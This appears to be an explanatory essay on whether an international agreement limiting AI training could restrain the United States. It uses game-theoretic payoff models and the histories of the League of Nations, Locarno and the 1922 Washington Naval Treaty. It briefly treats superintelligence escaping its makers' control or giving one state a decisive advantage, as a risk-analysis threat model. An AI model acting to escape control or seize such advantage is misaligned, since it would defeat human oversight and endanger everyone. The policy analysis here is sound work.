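# Can an international agreement on AI development bind the most powerful state?

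## Why the strongest state is the hardest to bind

In an international agreement on AI development, governments promise to limit how they, or the companies under their laws, build advanced AI. These limits usually apply to training, when developers run a model through vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. People who want such limits worry most about superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its makers might lose control of it, or they might keep control and give their government a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that a state can secure the outcomes it prefers and keep that position indefinitely.

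An international limit on AI development has little value unless it restrains the dominant power, meaning the state with the greatest capability in whatever a treaty regulates. In AI, that is currently the United States.

Suppose the United States, China and a dozen other states sign a treaty capping the size of training runs, and everyone complies for two years. Then an American company works out that one run above the cap would produce a model well beyond anything abroad, and the president's advisers think the military and economic gain is worth the diplomatic trouble. The treaty binds the United States only if it makes the country act differently from how it would act without the treaty, including when compliance is against its interests. The two years of compliance are weak evidence of that, since perhaps nobody in America wanted a bigger run before. The other signatories could see this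 difficulty when they signed. It is called a commitment problem, and it arises when a promise is hard to believe because the promiser will later have the power and the motive to break it.

### Duty, detection and punishment

The United States takes on a legal duty when it ratifies the treaty, but a legal duty alone does not bind in the sense above. The duty may also be weaker than it looks, because many treaties have an exit clause that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a period of notice. Under such a clause, the president in the example could give notice, wait out the period and approve the run without breaking any law.

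Verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, looks fairly promising for very large training runs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper against racing to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a project would need data centres so big that rivals could spot them by satellite and other remote surveillance. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips would provide further checks. They concede that verification gets harder if developers learn to spread a run over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that matter for security. The country with the best laboratories presumably has the most such secrets to protect.

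Verification detects breaches but does not punish them. If satellite photographs showed that the Americans had cheated, Beijing would still have to decide what to do. Enforcement machinery means standing bodies or agreed powers to punish or stop a violator, such as sanctions, seizure or military force. States have tried to build it on two kinds of promise. Under collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Under a mutual guarantee, each party promises to respect the others' security and to help any of them that is wronged. Members may break either promise because they would rather not fight, and a single member's veto can block the body set up to enforce it, even when the other members want to act.

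When no outside enforcer can punish violators, an agreement will hold only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it would be worse off breaking it. Whether the United States would keep such an agreement depends on what it gets from the agreement and how well it would do without one.

### What a dominant power might want from a pact

The strongest state might want an agreement partly for protection from accidents. Advocates of a race assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing a war. They add that the advantage would only arise if capabilities jumped very fast, because a slow climb would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But a fast jump would also leave engineers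 the least time to work out controls. A state's own caution can lower the risk of accidents at home but not abroad, so a pact can offer protection that unilateral restraint can't.

Another is protection from preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. If China or Russia believed that American superintelligence would make their nuclear deterrents useless, they would have a reason to strike the data centres and chip plants before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing state might avoid such an attack, and reject them all. Its rivals might not grasp what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. It might hide the project, but the project's size makes that unlikely. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that implies a contest so close that nobody can spare time for safety. I think Katzke and Futerman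 leave out a fourth possibility, that a rival understands the stakes, sees the project and still does nothing.

When the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it did not attack the Soviet Union, although it had good reason to expect the Soviets to build their own.

The leader may also fear being overtaken. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes this passage and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, a question nobody could answer clearly. A pact that verifiably slowed China as well would address this fear, and a government that feels uneasy however large its lead ought to value such a pact highly.

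### How large the American lead is

By most measures, the United States leads China in AI by a matter of months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. On that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

Several of the 2026 figures compare open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, with closed ones. This gap roughly approximates the national one, because Chinese companies publish most of their best models with open weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of open models at four months, or eight points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute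 (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and an October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months.

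The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard in March. That figure measures the gap in ratings, so it and estimates of the lead in time can both be right.

The United States may not need a pact to stay ahead of China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, and puts China's lag at 13 to 14 months if it could not copy and learn from American advances. Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and a block on such copying could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. If so, it could get much of the safety of a treaty without needing other countries to agree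 to one.

### When keeping the promise pays

A simple repeated game shows why a good alternative to an agreement weakens a state's promise to comply. While everyone complies, the state receives a payoff c in each period. If it cheats, it receives g for one period, the others find out, the pact collapses permanently, and the state receives d in each period after that. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the value the state places today on one unit of payoff in the next period.

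Complying for ever is worth c + wc + w²c + …, which sums to c/(1 − w). Cheating is worth g + wd/(1 − w). The state complies if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives the condition

w ≥ (g − c)/(g − d).

The numerator is the temptation, what the cheat gains in the first period. The denominator is the drop from the cheat's windfall to life after the collapse. With illustrative numbers:

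| State | c | g | d | Lowest weight at which it complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the pact | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Does nearly as well alone | 3 | 5 | 2.8 | about 0.91 |
| Does just as well alone | 3 | 5 | 3 | none below 1 |

The temptation is the same in every row. Only d changes, and d is what distinguishes a dominant power from other states. A weak government with w = 0.8, for example, would keep a treaty that an equally patient strong one would break. In the last row, the strong state loses nothing if the pact collapses, so no amount of patience would stop it from breaking the pact.

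Faster detection is one remedy that follows from the formula. If a state values a payoff one year away at 0.8 of a payoff now, it values one three months away at about 0.95. Cutting the time others need to discover a breach from a year to three months is therefore enough to make the state in the middle row comply instead of cheat. Faster detection does not change what the state in the last row does.

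The other parties could also pay the strong state to comply. To bring the middle row's threshold back to 0.50, they would have to raise the strong state's c from 3 to 3.9. If that 0.9 comes out of the weaker state's payoff, the weaker state is left with 2.1 and its threshold rises to about 0.73. Both states would then comply at a weight of 0.8, but the weaker one would have paid the stronger one to accept the same rule.

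Among other simplifications, the game assumes that conditions stay the same over time. It therefore doesn't cover a state that gains a permanent advantage by cheating once, which is what people fear superintelligence could make possible.

### When racing harms the racer

Katzke and Futerman argue that cheating would not benefit a state, because superintelligence is so dangerous to whoever builds it that g is less than c. The numerator is then negative, so even an impatient state complies as long as it expects the others to comply.

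They call this a trust dilemma and contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits their argument only if you read the column player's payoff first.) Each state does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Which one results depends on how confident each state is that the other will hold back.

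A state that thinks the other will comply with probability p expects a payoff of 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, and that the prospect of a ruinous race may be enough to enforce an agreement.

That figure is low largely because the state left behind gets a payoff of 0, only one point worse than a mutual race. Yet the same paper describes being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst case. If the payoff is −20 instead, the required confidence rises to about 72%, and inspectors would need much stronger evidence.

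The paper gives an example closer to how a government might reason. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence it builds will escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would decide not to build.

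The main question is whether leaders believe that racing would hurt them. Katzke and Futerman set out to criticise the case for racing on its own terms, and they assume that states care about survival and not supremacy, so their argument doesn't apply to a government with other aims. It is least likely to apply to the dominant power, which, with a comfortable lead, can convince itself that it has time to be careful and that nobody is close enough to punish it. Amodei, whom they quote, wants democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. For a president who thinks this way, the repeated game applies again, with g above c and a high d.

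### When the others can threaten the strongest

The other parties could also make that president comply by pushing d down through force or sanctions. Whether they can depends first on how power is distributed. *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose, models states as holders of resources, where a coalition with more than half of the total can overcome everyone else.

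Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the power among them. The two weaker states together hold 60 percent, so they can credibly threaten the leader. But the leader may be able to prevent this by offering the smallest state a favourable deal, since the two would then hold 65 percent against the other's 35. If the shares are instead 60, 25 and 15 percent, the leader has little need for a deal, because the two weaker states together hold only 40 percent and it can ignore them both. Whether the strongest state holds more than half the power therefore matters much more than its lead over the runner-up.

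It is hard to say which side of that line the United States is on. A 16-to-1 ratio in computing power between the two countries' top laboratories would give the American ones about 94% of the combined total. But the United States has no such lead in soldiers, factories or trade, and a threat to stop buying or selling depends on those resources.

Nuclear weapons change this calculation, because a state with 15% of the world's power can still destroy the leader's cities if its arsenal survives a first strike. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and yet be unwilling to lose one major city in it. The threat of retaliation therefore protects weaker states from conquest even when power is split 60/25/15. It also protects the leader. At 40/35/25, the other two states together hold more power, but they could not invade a nuclear-armed United States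 to shut down a data centre. States could still threaten each other with sanctions, sabotage, cyberattacks or a conventional strike that the attacker hopes to keep limited. If superintelligence one day made retaliation impossible, shares of power would again determine who could coerce whom, and the United States would hold far more than half.

### The enforcement dilemma

Suppose the signatories decided that none of this was enough and created an international body that could stop the American run against Washington's will. It would need more usable force than the United States has. But a body able to coerce the strongest state could coerce any state, and no outside power could restrain it. Even if its staff were honest and its charter narrow, everyone would depend on both staying that way. The danger would be greater still if the body held advanced AI to enforce the ban on others. Giving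 the United States a veto over the body's decisions would make it safer for America, but Washington could then block any decision to stop the American run, which is the case the body was created for.

Without a body to enforce it, the pact works only if its members have their own reasons to comply, and it may last only while the strongest state wants it to. A treaty can still reward that state for staying, expose cheating sooner, or make collapse more damaging by tying other benefits to compliance. Governments have tried versions of all these in agreements on navies, nuclear and chemical weapons, and trade.

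Four questions bring out how each attempt worked:

1. What did the strongest party give up? If it gave up only what it did not want, the treaty never faced a test.
2. What did it get in return, and could it have had the same without the treaty?
3. Who could detect a breach, and who could answer one?
4. How did the arrangement end, or where does it now stand?

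## The League of Nations and the Locarno guarantee, 1919 to 1936

The League of Nations, which began work in January 1920, was the first attempt to hold the great powers to one set of rules through a permanent organisation. Its founders had to decide whether it should have the power to force its members to obey. Immanuel Kant had argued against such a power in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*.

### Kant's federation

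Kant compared states to people who live without a government. Each state judges its own disputes, and war settles them. People escape this condition by submitting to common laws and a power that enforces them, and Kant accepted that reason recommended the same cure for states, which would mean a world republic. He did not advocate one, partly because states did not want to give up their independence. He also feared that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would weaken as its territory grew, until it became a soulless despotism and finally collapsed into anarchy.

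Kant therefore proposed a federation that states would join freely to keep the peace, with no power to compel them. He expected restraint to come from within each member state, because under a "republican" constitution the citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war would have a say in starting it, and they would usually hesitate. The historian Alan Sharp notes in a survey of collective security that Kant was not especially hopeful, since he thought people would learn to be this rational only through long and bitter experience.

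Kant also hoped that one powerful and enlightened people would form a republic and start a federation that other states would join. He said little about what would happen if that republic stayed out. In 1918 the United States looked like the republic he had in mind. Britain, France and Italy depended on it completely for food and finance, according to Sharp, and President Woodrow Wilson insisted that the peace conference begin by creating the League.

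### How the Covenant worked

Under Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant, the organisation's founding treaty, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside attack. If an attack came, the Council, made up of the great powers and a few elected members, would advise on how to fulfil this promise. The article did not oblige members to send troops.

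The rules on going to war were looser than that promise. Members in a serious quarrel had to take it to arbitration, a court or the Council, and wait three months after the ruling before fighting. The Council had six months to report. If everyone on it except the parties agreed on the report, no member could lawfully attack a state that complied with it. If they disagreed, members could again do what they thought right, including going to war. A government willing to wait could therefore sometimes fight without breaking these rules.

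Article 16 dealt with a member that went to war in breach of its commitments under the League Covenant. Every other member had to cut off trade, finance and travel with it immediately, but the Council could only recommend what forces each should contribute. Sharp explains that Wilson's first draft would have put the offender automatically at war with every other member. Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could take the United States into a war. Under the final wording, the breach counted as an act of war against every other member, but each could decide whether to fight.

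Most League decisions needed the agreement of every member present, so each had a veto. Any member could leave on two years' notice if it had met its obligations.

Léon Bourgeois, a French delegate, wanted a military force behind the League and warned that the Covenant would otherwise be only an ornate piece of literature. Wilson and Lord Robert Cecil, the leading British negotiator, refused. They avoided creating a body that might threaten its own members and relied on public opinion to deter aggressors. Cecil also doubted the Covenant's promises, asking "Yes, but do any of us mean it?" when Wilson insisted on Article 10.

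Several governments soon resisted the League's collective security obligations. Canada tried four times to delete or weaken Article 10. In 1921 the League's Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted amendments that would have let the Council postpone sanctions for particular countries, but these never came into force. By 1926, according to Sharp, the British Foreign Office had accepted that each state would decide what to contribute to sanctions. The economic penalties were still automatic on paper, but they had become voluntary in practice before anyone tried to use them.

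### Why the United States stayed out

Wilson needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the League's Covenant. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposed accepting the treaty with reservations. Under the most important one, which concerned Article 10, the United States would have no obligation to protect another country's territory or independence, or to use its forces under any part of the treaty, unless Congress approved the action in that case.

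Lodge's terms changed less in law than the quarrel over them suggests. The Council could not order American troops into battle anyway, and Lansing had already made the point about Congress. But Wilson considered Article 10 a moral commitment at the heart of the League, and he thought announcing that America might not honour it would destroy its value. He told Democratic senators that Lodge's terms would nullify the treaty and urged them to vote against it in that form.

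On 19 November 1919, the Senate rejected the treaty twice, by 55 votes to 39 with reservations and by 53 to 38 without them. On 19 March 1920, it voted on the treaty with a revised set of reservations. The result was 49 for and 35 against, seven votes short of the two-thirds needed. Most of the 35 were Democrats following Wilson, so the United States stayed out of the League partly because its president would not accept a weaker promise.

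Stromberg, in *Collective Security*, puts more weight on the fear that a foreign organisation would summon American soldiers to fight abroad. The League also had little to offer the United States in return for that risk. No member could easily threaten a country with an ocean on either side, and American banks and farms supplied the Europeans on whom the League depended. In terms of the repeated game, the United States had a high d because it did well without any pact.

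In its separate peace treaty with Germany in 1921, the United States made explicit that it would not be bound by the Covenant or by any League action unless it expressly consented, as the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* records.

America's absence also made sanctions against other states harder to use. The League's main weapon was a blockade, which the Royal Navy would probably have had to enforce. If American merchants kept trading with the blockaded country, Britain would have to let their ships through or risk a clash with the United States. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, told a conference of the Empire's leaders in 1921 that a League without America would be useless.

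France lost a more specific protection. On the day the Treaty of Versailles was signed, Britain and the United States had each agreed to help France immediately if Germany attacked it without provocation. The US State Department's *Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)* explains that they did so because the limits on German forces in the Rhineland might not be enough to keep France safe. The Senate never approved the American agreement, and the British one lapsed with it.

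### What Britain promised at Locarno

Britain offered France a narrower guarantee in October 1925, at a conference in the Swiss town of Locarno. The treaty, reproduced in the US State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, covered Germany's borders with France and Belgium and the demilitarised Rhineland, the part of western Germany where the Treaty of Versailles banned German troops and fortifications. All five signatories guaranteed this settlement. Germany promised not to attack France or Belgium, and they made the same promise to Germany. Britain and Italy, whose own borders were not at stake, would help the victim of a breach, whichever side it was on.

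Ordinarily, a state that alleged a breach would go to the League Council. If the Council agreed, it would notify the signatories, and each had to help the victim immediately. In a "flagrant" case, they had to help before the Council ruled. But each guarantor could first decide for itself whether the act was unprovoked aggression and whether immediate action was necessary because troops had crossed the border, fighting had started or forces had assembled in the demilitarised zone. The Council would still give its findings later, and the signatories had to follow its recommendations if every Council member not involved in the fighting agreed to them.

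Britain had bargained for this discretion. Its foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, did not want a German violation of the zone to automatically commit British troops to France. His French counterpart, Aristide Briand, wanted to treat any violation as aggression. They compromised in August 1925. If Germany started building fortifications in the zone, for instance, nobody would act until the Council had examined the matter. Britain would send immediate military help only against a serious threat that gave the aggressor a distinct advantage. *Peace of Europe*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that October, relayed the Daily Telegraph's view that Britain kept the full right to judge whether an act required it to intervene.

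Britain wanted European security with as little burden to itself as possible, according to Bartlett in *Locarno, treaties of*, and it refused to back French commitments further east. Germany signed arbitration treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia but did not guarantee its borders with them. *What's the context* (2015), a British government history article, describes how France made up for this by signing treaties of mutual assistance with both countries.

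Those treaties added to Britain's risk. According to *Locarno 1925*, the negotiators reworded the pact so that France could attack Germany if the League decided to respond to a German attack on Poland or Czechoslovakia. War could therefore spread from an eastern border that Britain had refused to guarantee to the western border it had guaranteed. Britain also had to be ready to defend either side, which made it awkward to plan with French generals for a war against Germany.

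France was the strongest party on land in 1925, because Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men. French and Belgian troops had invaded Germany's Ruhr district two years before. Under Locarno, France gave up the right to do so again on its own authority. Time's *The Treaties* noted that a sudden French move into the Rhineland would trigger the guarantee just as a German one would. In return, France got the British promise it had lost in 1920.

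France kept to the Locarno treaty, but this is weak evidence that the treaty bound it, because France had already given up trying to change the Rhineland settlement in its favour when it accepted the Dawes Plan for German reparations in 1924. Germany's position later changed the most. It promised restraint while it was weak and would have to keep that promise after it rearmed. No party could leave by giving notice. The treaty would end only one year after two-thirds of the League's Council decided that the League protected the signatories well enough.

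### Manchuria, Ethiopia and the Rhineland

Between 1931 and 1936, three great powers broke their promises under these agreements.

| Crisis | Act | Finding against the violator | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria | 18 September 1931 | 24 February 1933 | 17 months | Refusal to recognise the conquest |
| Ethiopia | 3 October 1935 | 7 October 1935 | 4 days | Partial economic sanctions |
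| Rhineland | 7 March 1936 | 19 March 1936 | 12 days | Negotiations, which failed |

Japan began its occupation of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, after an explosion that its own soldiers had staged. In October 1931 thirteen members of the Council voted for a resolution asking Japan to withdraw its troops. Japan's single vote against blocked it, because the Council was acting under an article that required unanimity. After a long inquiry, the Assembly found against Japan under a different procedure, in which the votes of the parties to the dispute did not count. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

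The official reason members did not impose sanctions on Japan was that Article 16 did not apply without a declaration of war. Sharp also mentions the chaos in China, Japan's legitimate interests in Manchuria, rivalry between Britain and France, and uncertainty about what Washington would do. The legal argument looks like an excuse, because the article covered any "resort to war" in breach of the rules and did not mention a declaration. Italy did not declare war on Ethiopia either, and the Council took four days to find it in breach.

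Ethiopia had appealed to the League nine months before Italy invaded. Britain and France were slow to respond because they wanted Italy's help against Nazi Germany, and in April 1935 they thought they had secured it. British voters wanted their government to support the League. Nearly 11 million people answered an unofficial survey that year. About 94% of those who voted on the question favoured economic measures against an aggressor, and 74% were willing to go as far as war. With an election coming, the British government called for sanctions.

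League members avoided the measures most likely to stop Italy's invasion of Ethiopia. They did not ban oil exports to Italy, and Britain did not close the Suez Canal, which Italian ships used to reach East Africa. An oil ban would have had a gap in any case, since the League had no authority over American suppliers. Britain and France also offered Italy a compromise deal while the sanctions were in force. Italy conquered Ethiopia, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936. Britain and France had sacrificed Ethiopia to keep Italy as an ally, but Italy soon sided with Germany.

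Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland while those sanctions were still in force. Germany said Locarno no longer bound it, because a new alliance between France and the Soviet Union had upset the balance of the pact. The preface to *Locarno A Collection Of Documents* makes the German case, objecting that France and the Soviet Union claimed a right to identify an aggressor without waiting for the League. But Germany had promised at Locarno to settle disputes like this through procedures involving judges, a conciliation commission and the Council.

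The Council found that Germany had violated the treaty, and on the ordinary reading of Locarno that finding obliged the guarantors to help France. None of them used force. Italy was under sanctions for aggression, so it was unlikely to enforce a peace treaty on the League's behalf. Britain had said since 1925 that it did not want to fight over the zone alone. France did not send its own army to drive the Germans out, which made others even less likely to do so.

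In April 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its obligations to them. That October, Germany promised to respect Belgian territory, and in May 1940 it invaded Belgium and France.

### Weak rules and unwilling governments

The delays in the table suggest that better detection would not have saved the League. Its members judged the Ethiopian case within days but still failed to protect Ethiopia. Quicker procedures might have helped in Manchuria, where Japan's veto gave it time to establish control. The Covenant could also have settled whether undeclared wars counted and included a prepared list of sanctions. But Britain and France knew what they could do about oil, the Suez Canal and the Rhineland, and decided that the risks were too high.

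Stromberg reports the critics' view that the League was never more than the sum of its members, and that the democracies lacked the will to resist the dictators. Some critics also argued that faith in the League weakened that will, because people came to think the League could stop the dictators without any national effort.

The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate, since the governments that later declined to act had written or weakened the rules. Devika Hovell, a lawyer at the London School of Economics, argues that repeatedly asking why collective security fails can turn into a search for a single culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Hovell on Theories of Collective Security* (2026). An armed League might have responded faster in 1935, but governments that would not risk war over Ethiopia were unlikely to have let an international army do so.

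### Can such a system restrain a great power?

Inis Claude argued in *Power and International Relations* (1962) that collective security needs power to be spread widely enough that no state can resist all the others. Even then, the others must want to act. Claude saw the great powers' veto in the United Nations as an admission that the organisation could not be used against them.

John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) concentrates on the trust that collective security requires. A state has to rely on others to defend it, and may not survive if they don't. It may also have to fight a friend or let a local war become a general one. Both are worse when the aggressor is strong, so each member has more reason to let others do the fighting.

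Stephen Walt reaches a similar conclusion in his 2025 Foreign Policy column, *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support*. If collective security means that all major powers renounce force and unite against any violator, he writes, it cannot have died because "it was never alive." He allows for more modest versions, such as alliances and arms control between rivals, but thinks these have not worked especially well and are getting weaker.

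Charles and Clifford Kupchan defended a looser version of collective security in two articles in 1991 and 1995. They proposed that a small group of great powers consult regularly and decide case by case how to respond to aggression, without an automatic duty to fight. They argued that members would exchange information and so have less reason to mistake each other's defensive preparations for threats. If an aggressor appeared, even an incomplete coalition would probably be stronger than the alliances that states would otherwise form in a hurry. If the group failed, its members could still fall back on those alliances.

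This answers part of Mearsheimer's objection, since states would not have to depend on the group for their survival. But it requires much less of strong states, and Richard Betts, quoted in *The Illusions of Collective Security* (The National Interest), complained that people apply the name "collective security" to arrangements that do not meet Wilson's definition. *Collective Security Dilemmas of collective security* (American Foreign Relations) argues that the system works only when most powers already agree about justice and aggression, which is when they need it least.

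*The Trouble with Collective Security* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 1995) observed that the 1991 Gulf War helped revive interest in collective security. But the war is a poor example of restraint on a dominant power, because the strongest state led the coalition that drove a much weaker one, Iraq, out of Kuwait. Henry Kissinger notes in *Diplomacy* that the United States sent a large force without waiting for international agreement, and that other countries could influence it only by joining in.

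The Kupchans took their model from the Concert of Europe, a nineteenth-century arrangement under which the great powers met to manage crises. Attendance was voluntary. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in July 1914, always said that he could have prevented the First World War if he could have made the other powers attend a conference.

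## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The five strongest naval powers, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922, while the League's members were arguing over sanctions. The treaty had no inspectors and no means of punishing violations, but the United States, the British Empire and Japan gave up large warships they had already started to build. The limits lasted until the end of 1936.

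Britain and the United States each had a claim to be the dominant power, since Britain had the biggest fleet and the United States had the money to build a bigger one. In 1916 Congress had approved 16 new capital ships (battleships and the faster but more lightly armoured battle cruisers). Fifteen were still unfinished in 1921. Japan planned 16 of its own, and the British government had reluctantly decided to keep up.

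### What each navy gave up

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The United States would scrap 15 old ships and its 15 unfinished ones, on which it had spent over $330 million, according to his speech in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The Spectator (1921) put the total at 845,740 tons.

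The final treaty was a little looser. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had nearly finished, so the United States completed two of its 15 and Britain built two new ships. The Americans turned two other hulls into aircraft carriers. Even so, the three countries scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships, as Maurer and Maurer (2023) report in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*.

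| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Capital ship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

These figures come from the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The capital ship limits applied to replacements, so Britain and the United States would reach equality only gradually, as old ships retired. With a few named exceptions, no signatory could start building a capital ship for ten years, and no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

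Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 50% larger than the defending fleet, as the historian Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer's collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). With Japan at 70%, American tonnage would be about 43% greater than Japan's, just under that margin, but at 60% it would be about 67% greater.

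To win Japan over, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan accepted the same rule for its outlying islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet attacking Japan would therefore have had to fight far from a fully equipped base.

The treaty would run until the end of 1936, and after that until any party gave two years' notice. One country's notice would end it for all five. A country at war could also suspend most of its obligations if it thought the war affected its naval defence.

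### Why the United States accepted parity

Congress was the main reason the United States negotiated naval cuts. It voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah that asked President Warren Harding to negotiate them with Britain and Japan. Harding wanted to finish the six battle cruisers in the 1916 programme, but the vote forced him to negotiate, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Voters wanted lower taxes after the war. The historian Thomas Buckley writes in Goldstein and Maurer's collection that the administration seriously doubted Congress would pay to finish the ships, let alone maintain them.

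Hughes was therefore giving up ships that his country might never have completed, and he got favourable terms in return. Buckley cites an estimate that, if all three countries had finished their programmes, the ratio of capital ship tonnage in 1928 would have been about 10 American to 11 British to 9 Japanese. The treaty made it 10 to 10 to 6. The American sacrifice looks larger if one counts only the newest ships, since the British Admiralty expected the United States to have 24 of these by 1928 and Britain 13.

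The United States also wanted to end the alliance between Britain and Japan, which dated from 1902 and was up for renewal. Harding's government thought Japan was using British support to expand in Asia, though it did not expect the alliance to cause a war with Britain. Britain agreed to replace the alliance with a four-power pact that required only consultation. Henry Cabot Lodge, who had led the Senate fight over the League and was now an American delegate, made the Senate vote on that pact before voting on the naval treaty. Only one senator then opposed the naval treaty, which, unlike Article 10 of the League's Covenant, did not commit the United States to defend anybody.

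Britain and Japan had to consider what would happen if they refused. Harding told a friendly journalist that he would start by talking sweetly, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." A refusal would also have helped him get money for warships from Congress. Maurer and Maurer quote Austen Chamberlain, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, each predicting that his country would lose such a race. Katō also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out.

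### Why cheating was hard to hide

A secret battleship would have had to sit in a shipyard for years while workers assembled up to 35,000 tons of steel and machinery. The treaty let a navy lay the keel of a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and bring the new one into service after 20, which suggests that construction took about three years. Governments had to tell one another when they authorised, started and finished each replacement, and how big it was, so an undeclared capital ship on the slipway was evidence of a breach.

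Suppose one navy had started an extra battleship, and its rivals had noticed after a year and immediately started their own. The cheater would have been one ship ahead for about a year, then faced an expensive race. Because construction was slow and visible, the gain from cheating was small. In a repeated game, this can make a pact self-enforcing if the other parties are able and willing to build in response.

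Compliance was only partly visible, because observers could count ships more easily than weigh them. Buckley writes that the lack of verification left room for small and large violations, and that most of the major ones came in the 1930s. There was also no tribunal to settle disputes about the rules. For example, the treaty allowed countries to modernise old battleships mainly to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and British officials complained that the United States was going too far in modernising its own.

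The pause in construction could also weaken the threat that held the treaty together. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, feared that ten years without new battleships would run down the shipyards, leaving Britain unable to respond if another country started building.

### The race moves to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller ships. Britain and the United States would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with Japan again at 60%. France, offended by its small share of battleships, accepted it only on condition that the treaty did not limit the numbers of smaller ships. Buckley thinks Britain would probably have blocked the limits anyway, because it wanted more cruisers to protect its empire. The final treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number a navy could build.

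Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes. In 1927 they met the United States in Geneva to extend the treaty's ratios to cruisers, but Britain said it needed 50 to 70 and the Americans refused to accept so many. Congress authorised 15 new American cruisers in 1929. A U.S. Navy history notes that navies also had room to build aircraft carriers, because they had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. Hedley Bull, a political scientist at Oxford, later warned American and Soviet negotiators that limits on nuclear missiles could shift competition in the same way. But cruisers were much cheaper than battleships, so the shift to cruisers did not cancel out the treaty's savings.

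The London treaty of 1930 closed part of the gap. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and agreed to scrap nine more capital ships between them. All five powers agreed in Article 1 to put off starting replacement capital ships until after 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps). France and Italy rejected the limits on smaller ships, so Britain insisted on a clause that let it exceed its own limits if either country built enough to threaten it. If Britain used the clause, the United States and Japan could build more too.

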